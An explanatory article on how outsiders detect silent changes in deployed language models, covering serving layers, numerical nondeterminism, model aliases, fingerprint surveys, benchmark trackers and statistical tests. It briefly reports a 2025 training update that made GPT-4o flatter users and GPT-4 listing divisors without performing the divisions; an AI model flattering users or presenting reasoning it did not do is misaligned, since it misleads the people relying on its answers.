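# Silent behavior changes in deployed AI models: how outsiders detect them, find their causes, and what providers should disclose

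## What lies behind a model name, and what counts as a silent change

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not run it themselves. They type into an app, or their software sends a request to an application programming interface (API), and a company's computers produce the answer. The request includes a model name, such as gpt-4o. An endpoint is the address where one provider accepts requests for one named model. The name often stays the same for a year or more while the provider changes what runs behind it, with or without announcing the change. A researcher who measured in March how often a model refuses dangerous requests therefore cannot assume that the figure still holds in June.

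GPT-5.6 Sol is an ordinary example of a model that changed while keeping its name. It arrived in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published four weeks later, OpenAI announced an update that made the model answer more directly, with tighter formatting and less unneeded detail. A subscriber who sent Sol the same request for a weekend itinerary in mid-July and again in mid-August would probably have got a shorter reply the second time. The update applied only to ordinary chats, and OpenAI did not change the GPT-5.6 Sol behind its Work and Codex products, so from then on the name referred to more than one model at the same time.

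OpenAI announced this update, so nobody had to discover it. Without the announcement, a subscriber with the two itineraries might have made any of four claims, each needing different evidence: that something had changed, that a particular part of the system had changed, that OpenAI had altered that part in a particular way, or that it had done so for a particular reason. OpenAI gave its reason (better everyday conversations) but did not specify whether the shorter answers came from retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, or both.

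### The layers of a served configuration

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) describe a public model name as a route to a service that the provider configures when the request arrives. The served configuration is everything that shapes the answer at that moment.

| Layer | What it does | How a change might show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn input text into predictions | The model starts agreeing with users on unrelated topics |
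| System prompt | Instructions that the provider or developer places before the user's message | Every answer turns chattier overnight |
| Retrieval and tools | Search indexes and programs that feed text to the model | A medical question draws on different web pages |
| Filters | Classifiers that check requests and answers and can block them | A chemistry answer breaks off halfway |
| Routing | Rules that send each request to a particular model or machine | Two colleagues ask the same thing in the same minute and get answers of different quality |
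| Inference settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits | Answers come faster and long calculations go wrong more often |
| Serving software | The code that prepares inputs and runs the arithmetic | The model misreads charts it used to read correctly |
| Hardware | The chips | Wording shifts slightly and quality stays put |

Providers change these layers separately. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more conversational, but kept the model's name. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists a September 25, 2026 fix for an image-encoding bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, and advises rerunning any evaluation that used images. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI could retune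 these classifiers without changing the model's weights.

A model's behavior can change through its weights or through its system prompt. A training update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents that same year in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok. A single symptom, such as shorter answers, might come from retraining, one new line in the system prompt, or a lower reasoning setting, and a user who sees only the answers has no direct way to tell which.

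### Tokens, probabilities and what an outsider can see

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The serving software draws the next token at random from these probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at $T=1$. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 88%, and raising it to 2 lowers it to 62%. At temperature zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the software always takes the most probable token. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at $T=1$. In this example, the logprobs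 are about −0.31 for the first token and −1.31 for the second.

Providers can reduce the cost of running a model in several ways. Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers at lower precision, which saves memory and slightly changes the logits. Distillation means training a smaller or cheaper model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI openly sells GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as a distilled model, under its own name. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model uses on intermediate reasoning before it answers. It ranges from low to max for the model on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. A developer who leaves it blank gets the provider's default, which OpenAI has changed between models. It was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. Each of those changes came with a new model name. If a provider changed the default under an existing name, the model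 would seem to users to have suddenly become careless or slow.

How much of this an outsider can observe depends on access. Some endpoints return only text, while others also return logprobs for the few most probable tokens at each step. Logprobs give an observer far more information, because each token then comes with several continuous numbers. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request, between 5 and 20 per token. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, returns no logprobs and does not accept a custom temperature. Outsiders have the fullest access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. An outsider can use these to run a reference copy under known conditions, though a company that hosts the same model may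 still be running something different.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Because the software draws tokens at random, two different answers to the same prompt don't show that a model has changed. Detecting a change requires comparing distributions of answers. Chauvin and colleagues write P for the distribution of answers from one endpoint and Q for the distribution from another, or from the same endpoint at a later time. The two are equivalent if and only if their distributions match for every prompt. A behavior change is then a lasting difference between P and Q, beyond ordinary random variation. If a model answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time in May and 40% in June, its behavior has changed, even though many people will have seen "yes" in both months.

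A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) repeats the usual explanation that the chips add up many partial sums in parallel, in an order that depends on scheduling, batch size and the choice of low-level routine.

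Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects the part about scheduling, because the same matrix multiplication run a thousand times on the same chip gives the same result to the last bit. It attributes the variation to batch size instead. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers, so other people's traffic alters the rounding in one's own answer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) takes the same view, and the lab's experiment supports it well.

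The lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A tiny rounding error usually has no effect, but it can swap the order of two candidate tokens that are almost tied. The texts then diverge because each token depends on the ones before it. When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the faster of the lab's two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

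Hardware can also affect a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports significant differences in answers after changes in batch size or in the number or version of GPUs, the chips that run the models. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy.

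The jitter is visible in logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the logprob of each candidate token fluctuated around a steady average. P includes that jitter because it averages over every batch and machine that might handle the request. An endpoint that is busy at noon and idle at midnight may therefore give slightly different distributions at those times even if nobody has changed anything, which is why the definition requires a *lasting* difference.

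### Aliases and dated snapshots

Some model names are aliases, which the provider may switch to a different model. OpenAI's chat-latest, for instance, received new models on October 7 and November 24, 2026. Others are snapshots, which the provider presents as fixed and usually labels with a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Google is more guarded, saying that stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It gives customers two weeks' notice by email before switching a "latest" alias to a different model.

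A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company used to put dates in its fixed names and also offered shorter aliases, which it typically moved to the newest snapshot within a week of release. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias.

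It is less clear what stays the same behind a fixed name. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that the company never silently changes an API model and would give a changed one a new name, with chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception. His comment, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, was about a price cut for the model o3. Sanders added that the cheaper o3 had the same weights and was not quantized. His promise concerns the model, while Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* also covers the system around it. It says that the weights behind a name stay fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behavior. The same page says that Anthropic does not update the "weights or configuration" of an existing name, so "configuration" there must mean something narrower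 than the served configuration.

### Four hard cases

A silent change is one that a provider makes to the served configuration without changing the model's public name or telling users at the time. A change can be silent whether or not it affects the model's outputs, and announced changes can affect outputs too.

A provider might add a filter against a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. The weights stay the same, and P and Q are equal for nearly all prompts. But for the jailbreak and harmless prompts that resemble it, the endpoint now returns refusals instead of answers. This counts as a behavior change because the definition requires P and Q to be equal for every prompt. Someone who monitors the endpoint with arithmetic questions will miss it.

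An A/B test on 5% of users is a harder case. If the provider assigns whole accounts, an outsider with one account has a 95% chance of seeing no change and a 5% chance of seeing a complete change that most other people cannot reproduce. Twenty independently assigned accounts would give about a 64% chance that at least one is in the test group. If the provider instead assigns each request at random, everybody gets the mixture 0.95P + 0.05Q, which can move the frequency of any given answer by at most five percentage points. In either case, the behavior has changed for those who get Q, so reporting that "the model changed" is incomplete without saying who is affected.

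The strict definition seems too broad when a provider moves a model to a faster chip. New hardware will almost certainly shift some probabilities slightly, so P and Q will differ. Chauvin and colleagues accept this and count any systematic difference, whatever its source, because it can affect reproducibility. For most purposes a looser definition is better. Under it, new hardware always changes the configuration, but it changes the behavior only if the shift exceeds the variation already present on the old hardware. Someone has to measure that shift, because rounding differences can affect the output of reasoning models. When OpenAI reworked its serving software in February 2026 and made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, it told developers that the weights were unchanged, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that the outputs stayed the same.

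The easy case is an alias that the provider repoints on an announced date. On January 13, 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini at a snapshot from December 2025 and named the older snapshot for anyone who wanted to stay on it. Behavior may well have changed, but the change was not silent because OpenAI announced the switch, although it would have seemed silent to a developer who never reads the changelog.

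### Referential stability, and a test of it

Ristea and Mavroudis treat all of this as a problem of reference. They define a resolution, $r$, as a mapping from an identifier $i$ (here, a model name) to a system configuration, or to nothing if the identifier leads nowhere. The identifier is referentially stable over a context $C$ if every observation $c$ within that context leads to the same configuration $s$:

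$$r(i;c)=s \quad \text{for all } c\in C$$

Whether a model name is stable depends on the context, which can be a period of time, a jurisdiction, a group of users or some combination. A name might be stable for American customers during one week but not over a year or across the groups in an A/B test. Ristea and Mavroudis compare model names to references in the version-control system Git. A Git branch moves with the newest work. A tag stays where it is by convention, but someone can still move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it always identifies the same content. An alias behaves like a branch and a dated snapshot like a tag, but customers of hosted models usually get nothing like a commit hash.

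Ristea and Mavroudis call a security claim "bound" if the name it relies on leads to a configuration and stays stable over the context in which people will use the claim. An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but nobody can get back to that system to check. The definition is imprecise because it requires the same configuration but describes failure as a name leading to "materially different" ones, and they set no threshold for what is material.

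To see how a real identifier performs, Ristea and Mavroudis surveyed system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI returns with API answers. OpenAI says the code represents the backend configuration and advises developers to monitor it. It says outputs should "mostly be identical" if the code, the request settings and the seed (a number that steers the random draws) all match. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names. For each name, they made 116 runs of 100 requests, about two runs a day. They sent the same prompt every time, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, from a single US account. Because they kept everything on their side constant, any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

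| Model name | Share of the most common code | Distinct codes in 11,600 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

OpenAI's guide to the field (2023) used the phrase "a few times a year", apparently to describe how often the backend changes. By 2026, even the most stable dated name returned 37 codes in two months. If the code represents the backend configuration, as OpenAI maintains, a dated name does not correspond to a single configuration.

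The codes also carry some information about which snapshot is behind an alias. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation, and none with the other two gpt-4o snapshots. The gpt-4.1 alias shared 156 with its dated version. OpenAI now marks the field containing these codes as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer Responses API, so this information may not be available for much longer.

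Many of the codes in the table were in use at the same time, so the table should not be read as 129 changes in the behavior of gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A developer who posted *AI model fingerprints are not unique* on OpenAI's forum got two different codes for one model name within four calls, which looks more like requests reaching different machines than like successive updates. OpenAI has never published exactly what makes the code change. Ristea and Mavroudis report no comparison of the answers that came with the codes, and they describe the variation as noise that any outside test of a model's identity must tolerate.

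The limited evidence on the outputs suggests they were stable. Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs from gpt-4o-2024-08-06 every hour between June and December 2025 and detected no change. However, they had set their detection threshold high enough to ignore small shifts, and their monitoring ended about three months before the survey of codes began.

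## Repeating the same tests over time, and how the scores mislead

When an endpoint returns no logprobs, outsiders have only the text of its answers. The oldest way to use that text is longitudinal evaluation, which means running the same test set on the same endpoint at intervals and comparing the scores. This needs no special access, and anyone can understand the result. But scores can also fall for reasons that don't involve the model.

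Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the method famous in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave eight sets of questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that then ran ChatGPT, at temperature 0.1 and with the default system prompt. OpenAI offered both snapshots under separate dates, so the change was not silent, and the study shows what repeated scoring can reveal when the tester already knows about an update.

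| Test | Questions | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 500 | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (share answered) | 100 | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Opinion-poll questions (share answered) | 1,506 | 97.6% → 22.1% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
| Factual questions that take several steps | 7,405 | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
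| Code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 50 | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| US medical licensing exam | 340 | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

Chen and colleagues checked whether randomness could explain one of these results. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the poll questions in June than in March. Two runs of the same snapshot disagreed on only 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness can't explain most of the 27%. Something had clearly changed in both models, and the debate that followed was about what it was.

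### The dispute over the prime numbers

The prime-number result got most of the attention, and the drop was even larger in the study's first version. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". They then tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that no small factor would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite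 direction. In the March answers, they found that GPT-4 listed all the divisors it needed to check, then gave a result without doing the divisions. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues' later version, from October 2023, tests 500 primes and 500 composites, and its results largely support this. GPT-4's accuracy on the primes again fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while its accuracy on the composites rose from about 70% to 99.8%. A test using only composites would have shown a marked improvement over the same three months.

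Still, accuracy on the balanced set fell by 33 points, whereas it would have stayed at about 50% if the model had only switched from one blind guess to another. The two teams' results differ because they tested different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could write that 16450 ends in 0 and correctly answer that it isn't prime. By June, GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out steps, although the researchers still told it to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When they left that instruction out, the March version scored only 59.6%. Most of the 33-point drop therefore came from the June version not following an instruction that the March version had followed.

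The June version of GPT-4 did worse on the code test because it wrapped its programs in the triple backquotes that make a chat window display text as code. A Python interpreter can't run a file with those marks in it, so the programs failed. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the March version scored 52% and the June version 70%.

### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply distinguishes capability, what a model can do given a suitable prompt, from behavior, what it does with the prompt it actually gets. They argue that capabilities come from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Behavior depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheap and frequent, so behavior should change considerably while capability stays the same. This assumes that the provider keeps the same pre-trained model under the same name.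 If the provider substituted a distilled model, capability could fall too, and a single score would look much the same whether capability had fallen or only behavior had changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress that the distinction matters less to users than one might think. A developer whose software passed GPT-4's output straight to a Python interpreter saw it fail 90% of the time in June. For that developer, 10% was the right number, even though the code inside the backquotes had improved. The 70% figure is more relevant to whether OpenAI had swapped in a weaker model. Chen and colleagues did not accuse OpenAI of doing that, as Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor.

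A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. In a 2026 case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some scientific questions as a safety measure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, retry the questions Fable 5 refused. It scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows. If a provider tightened a similar filter on an existing model, a tracker that counts refusals as wrong answers could record a drop of nearly 40 points even though the model's weights had not changed.

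### How many questions it takes

Suppose a model answers 94% of some kind of question correctly and an auditor wants to notice if that drops to 90%. A hundred questions are far too few, because luck alone typically moves each score by two or three. The auditor first has to choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of catching the drop if it is real. The number of independent questions for each date is then roughly

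$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With $p_1=0.94$ and $p_2=0.90$, this is 7.84 × 0.1464 / 0.0016, or about 720 questions per date. Halving the drop to two points raises the number to about 2,550. Luck also plays a larger part when a model gets about half the questions right, so telling 54% from 50% takes about 2,440.

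By this standard, several rows of the 2023 table are weak. If one treats the two dates as independent samples, chance could easily explain GPT-4's 4.5-point fall on 340 medical questions and could just about explain the 18-point improvement on 50 programs. The falls on the math questions are far too large to be chance.

An auditor can do better by asking the same questions on both dates and looking only at the ones whose result flips, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Questions that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, then add no noise. If $f$ is the share of questions that flip and $d$ is the change in the score, the requirement is roughly

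$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,f}{d^2}$$

In the best case, 4% of the answers change from right to wrong and none change from wrong to right, so $f$ is 0.04 and about 200 questions are enough to detect the fall from 94% to 90%.

Real models flip on more questions than that, even when nobody has changed them. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build web applications, tested two configurations that used the same model at temperature zero and differed only in what happened after a first attempt failed. Their first attempts should have matched, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. With $f$ at 0.115, the auditor needs about 560 questions to detect a fall from 94% to 90%, only about a fifth fewer than without pairing. Pairing helps more when scores are near the middle of the scale, where it would cut the number of questions from 2,440 to 560 at the same flip rate.

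The other remedy is to run the whole test several times on each date and average the results. Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for an agent to fix. Scores from single runs of the same system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis showed that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. A 3-point drop between a single run in May and a single run in June is therefore weak evidence that the model changed.

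Checking every day increases the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. At a 5% false-alarm rate per check, an auditor should expect about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changes. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Dividing the 5% by 30 keeps the monthly risk near 5%, but it raises the number of questions needed each day in the original example from about 720 to about 1,450. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if their statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum.

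### When the test changes and the model doesn't

This arithmetic assumes that only the model can change between the two dates. Many other parts of a test can change too, especially when testing coding agents. These tests use a harness, which is the software that gives the model tasks, runs its commands and collects the results. The commands run on a computer with limited memory and processing power, and a grader decides whether the result passes.

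Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* measures how computing resources alone affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allocations (p < 0.01). Anthropic tried six allocations, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to about three times the specified amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they had previously failed. A tracker that moved to a larger rented machine could therefore mistakenly report that every model had improved.

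The tasks themselves can be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. Such a repair does little harm to a leaderboard, but scores from before and after it aren't comparable, so a tester tracking a model over time needs to record the date and start a new series. Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 4.0, which also requires a new series because it recalibrates each task's time, processor and memory limits and drops the tasks that had become too easy.

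Graders can also change over time if they are AI models. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology*, the guide to a small public tracker that runs seven prompts six times a day, acknowledges that its judges are language models and may change at the same time as the models they judge. A tester can check for this by saving old answers and regrading them. If the March answers get lower marks in June than they got in March, the grader has changed. To check the rest of the testing setup, a tester can run an open-weight model on their own hardware as a control, because a drop that also shows up in the control didn't come from the provider.

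Sometimes the provider's own harness causes the decline. In January 2026 users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that the company had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. Claude Code did get worse for its users on those two days, but because of the harness fault, not because Anthropic had swapped the model.

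Old benchmarks can also mislead because developers train models on so much text that it may well include the published questions and answers. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) give this in *You've Changed* as a reason to doubt that benchmarks can detect changes. A model that has memorized an answer may keep giving it after its reasoning has got worse, so the score stays level when it should fall. Dima, Foulds and colleagues also doubt that versions cut down to 100 questions can reliably show whether a model has changed.

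### DailyBench and the trackers that followed

DailyBench, which Jacob Phillips set up in 2025, tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a broad academic benchmark. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer to keep paying. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that even a very cheap test, 100 multiple-choice algebra questions once an hour, would cost $332 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 14 cents for their own logprob method.

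Coding agents have since led to new trackers, which cost much more to run. Marginlab, which says it is independent of the model companies, started its tracker in response to a postmortem that Anthropic published in September 2025 about degraded answers. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. It uses the ordinary Claude Code program without a custom harness, so it measures what customers get but can't separate the model's effect from that of the product around it. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest changes in pass rate that the tracker treats as statistically significant: about 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350 and 2.3 points for four weeks' 1,400. These thresholds only limit false alarms, and the tracker would miss a real one-day drop of exactly 13.8 points about half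 the time.

Marginlab's maker agreed on Hacker News that the daily intervals were "quite large and not super useful" and said that larger samples were too expensive. Fifty tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 through the API, so Marginlab ran them on a $200-a-month subscription. In the January Hacker News discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same API price per task.

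AI Stupid Level follows 28 models and limits its workload differently, by repeating a few tasks many times. According to its *Claude Fable 5.1* page, it runs seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, plus four long reasoning sessions and nine tool-use tasks once a day. Its alarm is a Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far each day's result falls below the running average and fires when the total passes a threshold. One bad day adds little to the total, but a modest dip can trigger the alarm if it lasts for weeks. The alarm cannot fire until the detector has collected ten days of results after any change to the tests, which is a sensible guard against the problems in the previous section. On December 2, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a combined score of 93 ± 2.2, and about 70 days of results showed no sustained decline.

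That is decent evidence that Fable 5.1 did not undergo a large, lasting change on those tasks. It is much weaker evidence about coding in general, because repeating the same seven tasks doesn't test the model on any others. *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the limited set of tasks can matter. When it treated the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a sample from a wider population, 24 of 25 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard differed by no more than noise. The testing is also expensive. AI Stupid Level spends $38.65 a day on Fable 5.1 alone, nearly eight times what DailyBench spent on five models, and $26.59 of that goes to the daily reasoning run.

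Other trackers are less reliable. ModelRegression runs 30 tests a day in 10 categories, which by the arithmetic above could catch only a very large change. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, reported a statistically significant drop in Claude Code's pass rate, from a baseline of about 65% to 52%. But Brown sells a service for switching between models, the 52% comes from a single day, and testing 95 daily results at the 5% level would be expected to produce four or five "significant" ones by chance.

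### What user complaints are worth

Users complain that a model has gotten worse after most major releases, and there are good reasons to discount these complaints. In July 2023, Willison thought it more likely that the novelty of GPT-4 had worn off and people were noticing its flaws. People also give a model harder work as they come to trust it, and their projects grow. A coding agent that was impressive when it started with an empty folder may struggle by week six, when it has to work with 40,000 lines of its own code.

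Selective reporting can also mislead. If 2% of a model's answers are terrible and a million people each send it ten requests, about 860 of them will get three or more terrible answers by luck alone. Several of them may post about it in the same week, while hardly anyone posts that the model worked about as well as usual.

Yet users who complained have been right several times. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, recounts complaints about both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. On April 23 Anthropic published a postmortem that traced worse coding to a line in a system prompt. On May 15 the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, admitted that GPT-5.5 had performed worse there for the past 48 hours and blamed a pair of bugs. A tracker running 50 tasks a day would have had 100 results from those 48 hours, enough to detect a drop of about 10 points but not a smaller one. Users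 together send far more requests than any tracker and cover tasks that no benchmark includes, so it isn't surprising that they sometimes notice a change first.

Users complain whether or not a model has changed, so complaints alone are weak evidence of a change. They can be much stronger evidence when unconnected users describe the same new failure and date it to the same afternoon. Fading novelty is then a poor explanation, because novelty wears off at different times for different people. A complaint is most useful when it includes a saved prompt and the old answer, because anyone can then run a small longitudinal test by sending the prompt again many times and comparing the new answers with the old one.

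The complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 mostly lacked this kind of detail. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a short Chinese news item (the title is roughly "OpenAI sets about fixing GPT-6 Astra's loss of intelligence"), says that users went from praising the model to complaining about it within days of its release. Chinese-speaking users seemed to be affected most, and many believed that OpenAI was routing their requests to cheaper models. The item attributes the problem to a shortage of computing power but includes no measurements and quotes nobody at OpenAI. It says that an app update on September 15 helped some users but did not end the problem, and it recommends a homemade web page that tries to identify the model from the "random" numbers the model produces.

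If the complaints really were concentrated among Chinese speakers, that would suggest a difference in routing, which can vary by region or account, rather than fading novelty, which should affect everyone. But the complaint could equally have spread faster on Chinese forums. The relief after the update is also ambiguous, because people who expect a fix tend to notice good answers. These reports are a reason to test GPT-6 Astra from several countries and accounts, but they don't establish that the model had changed, let alone that OpenAI had substituted a cheaper one.

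## Testing whether the output distribution has moved

A benchmark score shows whether a model has become better or worse at something. Someone who only wants to know whether the model has changed can compare new answers with old ones without grading them. This comparison needs no answer key, works on any prompt and can take far fewer requests, because grading discards most of the information in an answer.

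In an extreme example from *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compared two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on coding problems. One was served by the company Perplexity, and the other was a copy they had quantized themselves. Both did so badly that their scores were close, but their outputs were easy to tell apart. Perplexity's copy wrote ordinary code that didn't work, while the quantized copy wrote things like "simulation!!!!!!!!!".

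The formal tool for such comparisons is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The tester collects answers from the old and new distributions and reduces the difference between them to one number, the test statistic. A permutation test can then show whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a number that large. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the statistic again. After a thousand such shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a statistic at least as large as the original. If 8 of the 1,000 did, p is 0.008.

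### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare whole passages of text. In their main simulations, they had a model continue 25 random Wikipedia snippets in five languages, each for 50 tokens at temperature 1. They collected an average of ten continuations per snippet for each side of the comparison, or 250 per side.

Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. It needs a kernel $k$, a rule that scores the similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$:

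$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y')+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

The kernel that worked best is related to the Hamming distance. It simply counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The model from earlier answered "yes" 70% of the time in May and 40% in June. Two May answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two June answers match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A May answer matches a June answer with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If the model hadn't changed, all three probabilities would be 0.58 and the MMD would be zero.

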